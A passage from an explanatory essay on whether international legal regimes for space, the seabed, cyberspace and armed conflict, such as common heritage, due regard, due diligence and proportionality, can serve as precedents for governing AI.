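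The two superpowers may not have taken the Moon talks very seriously either. *The Moon Agreement*, an article by two McGill University space lawyers, quotes a declassified American memorandum of September 1971 about the Soviet draft. American officials thought Moscow had proposed it "largely as a time consumer", to keep the UN committee busy, and decided to support it. The article suggests this may have broken the duty to negotiate in good faith.

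Timing also hurt the Moon Agreement. Seabed delegates wrote the mining rules before their convention opened for signature, so governments knew what they were rejecting and could later renegotiate particular clauses. Parties to the Moon Agreement promised only to set up a regime when mining "is about to become feasible". Ratifying it meant accepting the principle of sharing without knowing the terms. American space enthusiasts lobbied hard against it, warning that private investors would stay away.

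Many governments have since signed the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States launched in 2020. Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory on 19 October 2026, according to Shaw (2026), in *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*. As the McGill article notes, the accords affirm every UN space treaty except the Moon Agreement, and their signatories evidently intend to extract resources before any further international rules exist. A UN working group is still discussing space resources, and *Space Diplomacy Toward a Legal Regime for Space Resource Activities* (2026) reports that the group has not yet decided whether to borrow from the Antarctic and seabed regimes.

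The phrase "common heritage of humankind" returned to the sea in the 2023 agreement on biodiversity in the high seas, which came into force on 17 January 2026, according to High Seas Alliance's *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker*. The agreement lists it as a guiding principle, along with the freedom of scientific research. It covers, among other things, the genetic material of organisms in waters beyond any country's control, which companies use to develop drugs and enzymes. Delegates kept the idea of sharing but dropped the idea of a controlling authority, so nobody owns the organisms or licenses their collection. Collectors notify a central clearing-house, samples and sequence data go into accessible repositories, and richer parties pay into a fund while governments work out longer-term payments.

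### Due regard for other people's activities

The duty of "due regard" requires a state to consider other states' interests when it does something it is entitled to do. An early treaty version is Article 3(d) of the 1944 Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, which requires governments to have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft when they regulate their military ones. American military pilots still speak of flying "due regard" over the high seas, meaning that they are not following the international civil procedures and must keep clear of other traffic themselves.

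The 1958 Convention on the High Seas required states to exercise their freedoms with "reasonable regard" to the interests of others. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires "due regard to the corresponding interests" of other parties, and adds a duty to consult before an activity that might cause harmful interference. Article 87 of the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention replaced "reasonable regard" with "due regard". Similar wording doesn't prove that each set of drafters copied the last, and lawyers had long thought that shared freedoms need some limit of this kind. But the phrase was familiar, and governments accepted it each time without much trouble.

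States accepted the duty of "due regard" partly because it required so little in advance. Disputes have since given it content, and the law of the sea and space law have diverged in this respect. Countries in the Law of the Sea Convention can often take each other to a court or tribunal. In 2015 a tribunal considered Britain's creation of a marine reserve around the Chagos Islands, where Mauritius had fishing rights. It held that the regard a state owes depends on how important the other side's rights are, how badly the activity would harm them and whether there are alternatives, and that in most cases the state must at least consult. Britain lost on that point because it had not consulted properly.

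No tribunal has done the same for Article IX. Dolzer (1985), in *International Co-operation in Outer Space*, observed that governments had failed to agree on effective dispute settlement for space, and that the two general space treaties had no international system for checking compliance. Signatories of the Artemis Accords are now trying to give the phrase practical meaning through "safety zones", areas where operators on the Moon would notify each other and coordinate. Russia and China have not signed the Accords and had no part in working this out.

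### From the ship's flag to the space register

Registration moved further than due regard did and changed less. For centuries a ship has had the nationality of the country whose flag it flies, and on the high seas that country alone normally has jurisdiction over it. The 1919 Paris air convention gave aircraft the nationality of the country that registered them, and Article 17 of the Chicago Convention repeats this. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, a state that registers a space object keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it and anyone aboard, though the article does not use the word nationality.

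The UN had already opened a voluntary register of launches after a 1961 General Assembly resolution, and the Registration Convention, opened for signature in 1975, made reporting compulsory for its parties. The convention had 76 parties at the start of 2025. Governments use it, and UNOOSA's *Notifications from States & Organizations* (2026) lists filings this year from Russia, the United States, Bulgaria, New Zealand and others.

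A well-known defect of the flag system is that shipowners can register in a country that charges little and does few checks, such as Liberia or Panama. The 1958 convention called for a "genuine link" between ship and flag, but this did little to stop the practice, and other countries eventually responded by inspecting foreign ships in port.

Space lawyers avoided some of this by separating responsibility from registration. Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, states are responsible for national activities in space even when a company carries them out, and must give companies "authorization and continuing supervision". Under Article VII and the Liability Convention of 1972, every "launching state" is liable for damage, including the state that launched the object, the state that paid for the launch, and the state whose territory or facility was used. Moving a satellite to a more lenient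 register doesn't remove this liability, which is absolute for damage on the ground and depends on fault for damage in space.

Canada tested the liability rules, then only a few years old, after the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978. It claimed about six million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid three million in 1981, even though the two countries were Cold War opponents. Dolzer notes that the negotiations showed a need for a more precise definition of damage.

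The Outer Space Treaty borrowed a right of inspection from the Antarctic Treaty but weakened it. Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty lets the main parties send observers to any station at any time, and they have done so dozens of times. Bird reports that both the American and the Soviet drafts of the Outer Space Treaty took much of their content from earlier texts, including the Antarctic Treaty. Under Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty, stations on the Moon are open to other parties on a basis of reciprocity and with advance notice. The right does not cover satellites in orbit, which the superpowers were already using for spying. Nobody has used the right, since nobody has built a station on the Moon.

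### Why redistribution travelled badly

Dolzer argued in 1985 that the space agreements on rescuing astronauts, liability and registration passed easily because they left the space powers' freedom of action largely intact and introduced no major economic duties. Talks slowed once they reached the distribution of benefits. Negotiations over the sea followed the same pattern. Governments agreed early that nobody could own the seabed, but they did not reach terms that industrial countries would accept until 1994, after they had cut back the benefit-sharing.

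There is at least one exception. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, used to assign satellite positions to whoever came first. In 1977, as Hobe explains, it began reserving some positions for particular countries, including ones with no satellites. This redistribution worked, at least for some services. It probably helped that the positions were scarce and easy to number, and that rich countries already needed the ITU to prevent interference with their own signals.

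Vagueness helps a norm spread from one regime to another, but the registration rules were fairly precise and also spread well. Like due regard, they gave every government a similar benefit, such as warning of a hazard or a way to identify whose satellite had crashed. The common heritage principle required a few countries to give up an advantage they expected to have. It was accepted where those countries badly wanted something else in the same package.

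### The Outer Space Treaty as a model for AI

Verity Harding, formerly head of policy at the AI company DeepMind, has made the best-known case for using space law as a precedent. *Lessons from history* (Harding, 2020) argues that rival superpowers at a very dangerous moment agreed on basic principles for a technology whose future nobody could predict. The Outer Space Treaty was short and left a great deal out, which Harding calls "a feature and not a flaw" because a more ambitious text might not have been finished before the first Moon landing. In an interview on BCG Henderson Institute's *AI Needs You with Verity Harding*, Harding also warns against comparing AI to nuclear weapons, arguing that talk of an AI arms race helps to create one.

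In *Silicon Sovereigns*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2025) responds to Harding's 2024 book. He disputes Harding's description of AI as "a blank sheet for global norms", because general international law already applied to space, as it does to AI. He also finds space a curious example for an argument about public participation, since private interests now drive exploration and the American programme is dominated by Elon Musk, who is also a leading figure in AI. Chesterman thinks the most important divide in AI may be between governments and companies, which a treaty between rival governments does not settle.

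Others doubt that the treaty does much even in space. *Updating Cold War-era Outer Space Treaty long overdue* (Harvard Gazette, 2026) quotes Sandler, who wrote *Governing Outer Space* (2025), as saying that internationally "space is essentially not governed". That goes too far if it includes the register and the Canadian claim. Still, Harding's account leaves out how little the signatories had to give up. In 1967 neither superpower could settle or mine the Moon, so neither lost much by promising not to claim it. AI companies, by contrast, already sell their products to the public and to armies. The precedent may fit best for things that nobody can yet build and that several governments fear equally.

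Harding also writes that the drafters did not foresee private actors with the means to explore space. That may be so, but Article VI does cover companies, and it is arguably the part of the treaty most worth borrowing. An AI version would make each government internationally answerable for the developers under its jurisdiction and require it to license and keep supervising them. Article VI is stricter than the Council of Europe's AI convention because it makes a company's conduct the state's own responsibility. The launching-state rule would also suit AI, since the developer, data centre and investors may be in different countries, all of which could be liable together.

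State supervision would be harder to apply after a model's release. A launch is a single public event that a government can license, and a satellite stays one object, but it isn't clear which state should supervise a copy of a model that someone has retrained at home. Even for spacecraft, *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) finds that the meaning of "continuing supervision" becomes unclear on long missions. *Space AI* (2025) finds it unclear how the rules on responsibility and liability apply when a satellite's AI makes an unexpected decision that contributes to an accident. Liability in orbit depends on fault, so a victim would presumably have to show that some person or state was at fault.

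### Can something that companies own be common heritage?

In the 1970s, developing countries tried to extend the concept of common heritage to technology. Their coalition, the Group of 77, proposed a code of conduct on technology transfer whose preamble described technology as "part of universal human heritage" and claimed a right of access for every country. Wolfrum records that the draft of May 1980 had replaced this with a belief that technology is "key to the progress of mankind" and that all peoples have a right to benefit from it. Governments never adopted the code.

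Wye and Su (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence as A Common Heritage of Mankind*, revive the idea for AI. They propose treating AI's basic components as common heritage and freeing them from intellectual property rights, so that more people can experiment with them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports a narrower argument, that humanity as a whole created the "data commons" on which developers train models and so deserves a share of the benefits. It also describes benefit sharing more pragmatically, as one side of a deal, and gives the example of the Nagoya Protocol, under which users of a country's genetic resources share what they earn from them.

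The common heritage analogy seems weak for finished models. When the General Assembly declared the seabed common heritage, no company owned the minerals, so the declaration took nothing from anyone. A model belongs to the firm that paid to train it, and the governments that would have to consent are mostly those whose firms lead the field. The United States rejected common heritage for Moon minerals nobody had yet mined, so it seems unlikely to accept the principle for its companies' most valuable products.

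Pardo's concern was also different from the complaint about AI. He worried that the first countries to reach the seabed would take minerals that others could then never have. Using a model doesn't use it up, and the complaint is that firms keep others out. The obvious remedy is to publish the weights, but this cannot be reversed if the model turns out to be dangerous. An international authority holding models on mankind's behalf could restrict access for safety, but it would then be keeping others out itself.

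Compute resembles the seabed more closely, because chips are scarce and the time one user spends on them is unavailable to others. But data centres stand on national territory, where states have full sovereignty, so the seabed precedent does not apply to them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* considers pooling chips in a shared international cluster, which a group of countries could do by agreement without claiming that the chips belong to mankind.

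Training data is the most plausible candidate, although much of it has owners too, including authors with copyright and people with privacy rights. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which classifies ways of governing data, models and compute collectively, adds that opening data to everyone can do wrong, for example by violating an Indigenous community's authority over its own records. Declaring that all data belongs to mankind would override those claims.

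The high seas biodiversity treaty offers a more workable pattern than the seabed mining rules. A firm may collect genetic data from a place nobody owns and keep the product it develops, but the treaty's parties provide for notice of the collection and payments into a common fund. An AI agreement could similarly require developers to disclose what they collected and governments to contribute to a fund, while leaving the models privately owned.

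Space law has a precedent for information. Dolzer described how negotiators in the 1980s separated raw satellite images from the analysis that companies and governments later made of them. The UN's 1986 principles on remote sensing gave a photographed country access to the raw data about its territory on reasonable cost terms, but did not require its prior consent to the pictures. By analogy, a country whose public records and literature were used to train a model could claim the dataset but not the weights, though it could do very little with the data without its own computing power.

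## What did borrowing achieve for cyberspace?

Cyberspace is the closest precedent for AI because it is intangible, dual-use, and mostly run by private companies. Russia raised the subject in the UN General Assembly in 1998, and governments have argued since then about how states may behave in cyberspace. They have not written a general treaty. They have mostly declared that existing law applies online, then disagreed about what it requires.

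### Agreeing that old law applies

The General Assembly gave the work to small groups of government experts, who could report only if they all agreed. In 2013, a group of 15, including American, Russian and Chinese experts, concluded that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to states' use of digital technology. This borrowed a whole legal system at once, and states could accept it fairly easily because nobody had to name an operation that was illegal.

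A UN group of experts from 20 states added eleven voluntary norms in 2015. For example, states should not knowingly let their territory be used for wrongful acts online, should not attack another country's computer emergency response teams, and should help when another state's power grid or hospitals come under attack. Several norms restate existing law in softer words. Under one, states should not damage critical infrastructure when doing so would be "contrary to its obligations under international law", so a government that thinks its operation is lawful can also say it has kept the norm.

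The next group, of 25 experts, had to explain how the law applied. It collapsed in June 2017 because the experts could not agree on text about self-defence, the law of war, and countermeasures (otherwise unlawful steps that a state may take to make another stop breaking the law). Cuba's expert objected that such text would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations. *Drawing the Cyber Baseline*, a law journal article, records that Russia and China have questioned the law of war's place online on similar grounds. The American expert replied, in effect, that governments unwilling to affirm these rules must think they can do as they like. Each side had a point, since the law of war restricts fighting, but a state that affirms self-defence online also affirms a right to answer some hacks with force.

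In 2018 the General Assembly set up two rival groups, a Russian-backed one open to every UN member and an American-backed one of 25 experts. Both reached consensus in 2021. The experts named the law of war's principles, said that this law applies only in armed conflict, and asked for more study of how and when those principles apply. They also explained each of the eleven norms in some detail. A second group open to every member, the UN open-ended working group (OEWG), reaffirmed the norms in its final report in 2025.

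That report also led to a permanent UN forum called the Global Mechanism. Its first meeting, in March 2026, ended without agreement on an agenda, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*. Delegates adopted one in July, although some governments objected to letting outside organisations take part, as described in *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia pressed for legally binding agreements in the same session. AI came up mostly as a threat, because it finds software flaws faster and lets less skilled attackers do more. There were also requests not to duplicate the UN's separate talks on governing AI. The forum's working groups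 are due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026, more than 13 years after the experts agreed that the law applies.

### How the Tallinn Manual translated the rules

Lawyers moved faster than diplomats. In 2007, during Estonia's dispute with Russia over a Soviet war memorial, several weeks of cyberattacks disrupted Estonian banks, newspapers and government websites. A NATO-accredited research centre, the Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), opened in Tallinn the next year and invited independent experts to write down the law on cyber warfare. Michael Schmitt, an American law professor, edited the resulting *Tallinn Manual*. The first edition (2013) has 95 rules, and the second (2017) has 154 and also covers peacetime.

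The experts usually took an existing rule from a treaty or custom, identified what triggers it, and asked what the online equivalent would be. For example, the UN Charter prohibits the use of force, but it was drafted in 1945 without software in mind. The experts took a test from the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, which had looked at the scale and effects of an attack. The manual treats a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional use of force. Malware that opens a dam and drowns villagers would qualify, but propaganda would not.

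This method works well when a hack does the kind of damage a bomb does, but less well when nothing physical breaks. The law of war protects civilian "objects", and most of the experts thought that data was not an object because it is intangible. On that reading, erasing a country's pension records might not be an attack on a civilian object, even if it hurts more people than demolishing an office would. Other experts disagreed, and the commentary records both views. A model's weights are data too, so the same dispute would arise if one army deleted or corrupted another country's civilian model.

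The manual is not legally binding. Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany, in *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018), examined eleven cyber operations from the years after the first edition and asked whether governments had used its rules in response. They found it unclear whether states were ready to accept the rules, and found that states' interest in legal certainty was uneven. The sample is small and comes from the manual's early years, but it shows how governments responded to actual attacks, which is probably better evidence than their speeches.

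### Is sovereignty a rule?

Under Rule 4 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a state must not conduct cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. In May 2018 Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, accepted sovereignty as a general principle but was not persuaded that it creates a separate prohibition for cyber operations, beyond the existing ban on coercive intervention in another country's affairs.

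Suppose that British officials secretly enter a server in another country and delete a criminal gang's software, without coercing that country's government. If sovereignty is a rule, the operation may well be unlawful. If it is only a principle that other rules put into practice, the operation is probably lawful. France, Germany and the Netherlands treat it as a rule. The African Union went further in 2024 and called any unauthorised access by a state to digital infrastructure on another's territory unlawful. An analysis on Völkerrechtsblog, a German international law blog, traces the African position partly to development needs and limited technical capacity. Britain's narrower reading also suits its interests, since it has strong cyber forces. All sides accept the concept of sovereignty and the same treaties, so borrowing the concept did not settle whether such operations are lawful, which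 was the question that mattered to intelligence agencies.

Only 37 states, about a fifth of the UN's members, have published positions on how international law applies in cyberspace (Khotcholava, 2026, *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*). Most are in the global north. Scottish Legal News' *States urged to clarify legal weight of cyber positions* reports a study by Kubo Mačák, a law professor at Exeter, who finds that the positions contain real legal reasoning but that their exact legal weight is uncertain. Mačák wants governments to say whether they mean them as evidence of customary international law. Even so, far more positions exist now than when the 2017 talks failed.

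### Due diligence, from a smelter to a server

Due diligence is a state's duty to take reasonable steps to stop activity under its jurisdiction from harming other states. It has been borrowed for new subjects several times, and it is the norm in this field most often proposed for AI.

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. Canada and the United States set up a tribunal, which found no international ruling on air pollution and so itself borrowed from US federal law, drawing on Supreme Court cases between American states. In 1941 it held that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. It also imposed operating limits on the smelter.

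The International Court of Justice recognized a similar duty in 1949 through different reasoning. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, killing more than 40 sailors. The court never decided who laid the mines. It reasoned that Albania watched the strait so closely that it must have known about them, and so should have warned the ships. The court also found that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty when its navy later swept the channel without permission.

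Environmental lawyers combined the two strands. The 1972 Stockholm Declaration made states responsible for ensuring that activities within their jurisdiction do not damage the environment elsewhere. In 2010 the International Court of Justice traced the customary duty of prevention back to the Corfu case. Its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change held that states must meet a stringent standard of due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system. A government can breach this duty by failing to regulate private companies' emissions.

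The Corfu rule is attractive for cyberspace because a victim need not prove who launched an attack. It would be enough to show that a government knew about an attack coming from its territory and could reasonably have acted. One of the eleven norms of 2015 closely copies the Corfu wording but replaces the obligation with "should". In 2021 the experts explained that a state should take feasible steps to deal with such an attack if it learns of it or receives notice in good faith, but is not expected to monitor everything on its networks.

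Governments disagree about whether due diligence legally binds them online. The Tallinn experts thought it was already law. According to CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, Israel, New Zealand, Britain and Canada have presented it as a voluntary norm. EU Cyber Direct's *Due Diligence* also describes differences between European and Chinese views. The dispute is partly about the burden of proof. *Cyber due diligence in international law* (Dias and Coco, 2022), an Oxford report sponsored by Japan's government, calls "cyberspace" a fallacy. On that view, the machines sit in some state's territory, so the general duty covers them unless someone proves an exception. Sceptics want to see states behave as if the duty binds them online before calling it law there.

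Academics tried to break this deadlock with the Oxford Process, which Oxford University's ethics and law institute began in May 2020 in partnership with Microsoft, according to the Oxford Process' *About the Process*. Its short statements, each signed by more than 100 specialists, list protections that the signatories believe existing law already gives to hospitals, elections and other targets. In a talk reported in Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department who helped to start the process, said that the official groups "were all stalemated". He argued that governments tend to accept norms that someone has firmly declared, and noted that the UN has quoted the group. The evidence on due diligence is less encouraging. The first Oxford statement, on health care, treated due diligence as binding in May 2020, but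 all four of the governments listed above later published contrary views.

### Did states behave differently?

On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly called on all members to be guided by the eleven norms. On the same day, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors charged officers of Russian military intelligence with the attack in October 2020. Russia, whose expert had agreed to the norms, denies such operations. In June 2017, the month the expert talks collapsed, the NotPetya malware spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world and caused damage that the White House estimated at about $10 billion. Several governments blamed Russia in February 2018.

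The worldwide trend is no better than these two bad cases. State-linked cyber incidents are rising, according to *Multilateral cooperation and confidence-building in cyberspace*, an analysis from the German foreign policy institute SWP. Incident counts also rise when companies get better at spotting intrusions, and nobody knows how many attacks would have happened without the norms. But there is little sign that the norms held back the governments they were meant to restrain.

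The UN process created no inspectors, no body to decide who was responsible for an attack, and no penalties. Governments have instead assigned blame and imposed penalties themselves, through public accusations, indictments and sanctions. Albania, for example, broke off relations with Iran in 2022 after blaming it for an attack on government systems. Such responses are open mainly to states with good intelligence or powerful allies.

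A narrower promise, not borrowed from any older treaty, may have done better for a while. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither country would steal trade secrets online to help its own companies. The agreement covered one kind of conduct and was backed by a credible threat of sanctions. The security company FireEye reported the next June that intrusions by China-based groups had fallen sharply. The agreement cannot explain all of the decline, which began in 2014, after the United States charged five Chinese officers. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

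The borrowed norms gave governments a shared vocabulary for accusations. Accused of switching off Ukrainian hospitals' electricity by hacking, Russia denies involvement rather than claiming a right to do it. On Finnemore and Sikkink's test, this suggests that a norm exists, though denial is easy when proof takes five years. Governments can also agree on words without agreeing on what they mean. A commentary in War on the Rocks warns that terms such as "responsibility" and "security" often failed to translate across geopolitical divides in cyberspace, and sees the same risk in talk of "responsible AI".

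### Extending due diligence to AI

Cyber norms are now being used as a model for other fields. Lopez Conte (2026), in *From Cyberspace to AI*, looks to them for lessons for talks on military AI. Due diligence obligations could also cover non-military uses of AI because they do not depend on an armed conflict. Coco and Dias (2023), in *‘Handle with Care’*, argue that these obligations already apply to the use of AI. An essay on the legal site Just Security argues more broadly that most international rules are general enough to cover AI through "evolutionary interpretation", without treating AI as a weapon.

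*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) combines due diligence with human rights law. Courts have held that the right to life obliges governments to protect people from threats that officials did not create, including natural disasters, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has held that states can be responsible for environmental harm to people abroad. The article concludes that a state must address threats to life from AI development on its territory, even when the victims are elsewhere. The argument is weakest when the victims are abroad. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to hold other countries answerable for the effects of their emissions on people in Portugal, and the United States has never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights.

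It might be easier to prove that a government knew of a danger from AI than that it knew of a hidden cyberattack. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, treat technology leaders' own warnings as a reason for urgent international legal work. Such warnings would also make it hard for a government to claim that it did not know of the risk.

The version of due diligence borrowed for AI matters a good deal. The Corfu version concerns acts that violate another state's rights, and a company that trains a risky model has not obviously violated anyone's. The environmental version covers lawful activities that carry a risk of harm, which suits AI developers better, but the UN's International Law Commission limited its 2001 articles on preventing such harm to physical consequences. The articles could therefore cover a model that helps someone release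 a pathogen, but probably not one that floods a foreign election with fake posts.

Causation is also harder to prove. Trail's fumes drifted from one chimney to nearby farms, while an injury involving an AI model may also involve a user in a third country who meant to cause it. A claimant would have to argue that the developer's government failed to require reasonable precautions, such as testing or security for the weights. What counts as reasonable can also change. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the law of the sea tribunal said that measures that are diligent today may fall short later, in light of new scientific or technological knowledge, so governments would have to keep raising their requirements as models improve. For models with published weights, the duty would matter mostly before release.

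## Can the principles of the law of war govern civilian AI?

The law of war contains some of the most detailed rules governments have agreed on for protecting bystanders from a dangerous activity. Diplomats have spent years arguing about how those rules apply to hacking during armed conflict. Applying them to a model that answers patients' questions in a country at peace is a bigger step, because the drafters wrote most of the definitions with battles in mind.

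### What the rules require

Most of the modern text on the principles of the law of war is in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, or Additional Protocol I, which governments adopted in 1977. More than 170 states have joined it. The United States has not, although it accepts some of the main rules as customary law.

The principle of distinction in Article 48 requires the sides in a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only at military objectives. A building or vehicle is a military objective if its nature, location or use contributes effectively to military action and if destroying or capturing it would bring a definite military advantage. Anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian.

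Under the principle of proportionality, an attack on a military target can be lawful even if it kills civilians, but not if the expected harm to them would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The protocol does not set a numerical ratio for deciding what is excessive.

Article 57 requires people who plan an attack to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if a mistake becomes apparent. If several targets would bring a similar advantage, they must choose the one least dangerous to civilians.

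Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Article 1 repeats the Martens Clause, which says that where no treaty applies, people are still protected by established custom, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) casebook traces the clause to Fyodor Martens, who proposed it in 1899 as a compromise over fighters who did not qualify as prisoners of war.

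### Taking the war away

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. A company that runs a medical chatbot has no adversary and attacks nobody, and practically all its users are civilians. Applied to such a company, the principle of distinction would either repeat criminal law's ban on deliberately harming civilians or become a different rule under the same name, such as a duty to keep civilian and military versions of a model apart. That duty might be useful, but decades of practice in choosing bombing targets would give little guidance on how to carry it out.

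A developer also could not satisfy the principle by training a model to respect it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) uses distinction, proportionality and precaution as benchmarks for language models that make military decisions. It also cites the law professor Marco Sassòli, who points out that only human beings have duties under the law of war.

The principle of distinction affects civilian AI once a war starts. A data centre that hosts both a hospital's records and an army's targeting software may be a military objective because the army uses it. An attacker would then have to count the harm to patients when judging proportionality. Article 58 of Additional Protocol I requires governments to avoid, as far as feasible, placing military objectives in densely populated areas, which is a reason not to run army software on a city's commercial servers. These rules do not cover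 how a company should build a safe model.

General-purpose AI also makes the principle of distinction harder to apply within a war. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and lawyers decide what is direct partly by tracing how the civilian's act led to harm. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) considers civilians who use AI for cyber operations, as volunteers in the war between Russia and Ukraine might. The existing tests assume that the later steps are the work of identifiable people whose conduct lawyers can classify. But if a volunteer tells an AI agent to disrupt the enemy's railways, and the agent picks the targets and writes the code, no person carries out those steps.

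### One medical model and three kinds of proportionality

Proportionality is the hardest of these principles to apply to civilian AI, as an example shows. Suppose people consult a medical model 100 million times a year, its mistakes cause 100 deaths, and its good advice prevents 1,000. (All figures for this model, here and below, are invented.) The model then causes one death per million consultations and saves a net 900 lives a year.

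The law of war prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian deaths that are excessive in relation to the military advantage. A civilian AI model offers no military advantage, so if the rule is taken literally, every expected death is excessive and nobody may offer the model. The same reasoning would rule out most vaccines. Anyone borrowing the rule would have to replace military advantage, most obviously with benefit in general. A hundred deaths against a thousand lives saved is clearly not excessive, and 900 deaths might not be either. "Excessive" is also a more forgiving word than "greater", so a developer could even defend a model that caused 1,100 deaths and prevented 1,000, which an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject.

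A more faithful translation would be worse. In war, the attacker gains the advantage, and the civilians who die usually get nothing from it. If a company takes the attacker's place, its revenue becomes part of the advantage weighed against patients' lives.

Governments accepted such a loose rule for war because an army that could never risk a civilian death could hardly fight, and few states would have signed a treaty that forbade all such risk. The drafters therefore assumed that some civilians would die and set an upper limit. Other rules also apply. The attacker needs a lawful target and must take precautions, and Article 57 states that none of its provisions authorise attacks on civilians. Outside war and without those rules, the limit would come close to permitting any harm below it. A medical company doesn't need that allowance, because it can improve its product or delay it.

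Suppose a screening step that sends anyone with warning signs such as chest pain to an emergency line would cut deaths from 100 to 40. It would cost $2 million a year and lose none of the benefit. The model passes the converted law-of-war test with or without the screening step.

Human rights judges use a different test, also called proportionality, when a government restricts a right. They usually ask whether the government's aim is legitimate, whether the measure can achieve it, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the burden on the individual is fair. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022), which applies this body of law to AI, notes that most human rights can be weighed in this way, but the right not to be tortured cannot. If a public health service replaced its telephone advice line with the model, the availability of the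 screening step would count against the service on the third question, because screening would achieve the same aim with 60 fewer deaths. Judges would also consider who died. If 70 of the 100 were patients who wrote in a minority language, the lives saved overall would not answer their families' complaint.

This simplifies the law somewhat. Courts treat deaths more strictly than limits on speech or privacy, and if a private company ran the model, they would mainly ask whether the state had regulated it properly. They do accept some statistical harm. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights upheld Czech penalties for refusing compulsory childhood vaccination, although the government estimated that five or six of the roughly 100,000 children vaccinated each year suffered serious harm. The judges gave weight to the checks doctors make before vaccinating each child, which are rather like the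 screening step.

Product safety law is mostly national or European, and it puts more weight on the individual victim. The EU's 2024 directive on product liability covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A family that proves that a defect caused a death can get compensation without showing that the company was careless, and the 1,000 people saved do not reduce the award. American courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm, and the screening step looks like one. European regulators weigh a medical device's benefits against its risks, but the manufacturer must also reduce those risks as far as possible. On these invented figures, the company could probably sell the model only with the screening step, and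 it might still have to pay compensation for some of the remaining 40 deaths.

Real cases would be less clear-cut, because in the EU the manufacturer's intended purpose largely decides whether software counts as a medical device. A company that sells a general-purpose model can say it never intended the model for medical use, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

"Proportionality" has yet another meaning in AI regulation. Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) accept that their scrutiny of a model should be proportionate to its systemic risk. This concerns how much testing a developer must do and doesn't involve weighing deaths against benefits. Delegates could easily agree to put the word in an AI treaty while having different tests in mind.

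Rosen (2024), in *How to Make Military AI Governance More Robust*, gives a reason to prefer the human rights version. Human rights law protects people better outside armed conflict, and Rosen warns that the exceptional rules of war could become the default across military uses of AI. The wartime test could likewise become the default in hospitals if negotiators borrowed it because its name was familiar.

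### Review before use

Article 36 is a better candidate, partly because it is one of the few law-of-war rules that apply in peacetime. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) describes how lawyers conducting a review, with engineers' help, check the weapon against all the international law that binds their state, including human rights and environmental treaties. They can reject the weapon or approve it with conditions.

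AI makes this harder. A system may distinguish soldiers from civilians in every test without anyone being able to explain why, and it may behave differently in a place unlike its training data. It may also keep learning after approval, and an enemy may alter a school bus so that the system mistakes it for a military vehicle. When engineers cannot resolve such doubts, Buchan suggests that reviewers limit the system to defensive use or predictable surroundings, or require direct human control. Similar conditions would suit civilian AI. A health regulator could approve the medical model for sorting routine enquiries but forbid it from recommending doses.

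AI companies already do something comparable when they evaluate models before release. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models who sign the EU code must first write a safety framework that sets out risk categories, mitigations and the events that trigger an evaluation.

A military lawyer reviewing a new weapon starts with existing prohibitions, such as the ban on weapons that cannot be directed at a specific target. A model evaluator can measure capabilities, such as how much a model would help someone build a weapon, but needs a limit to compare them with, and companies set many of those limits themselves. Negotiators who borrowed the duty to review weapons and applied it to civilian AI would still have to write the standard.

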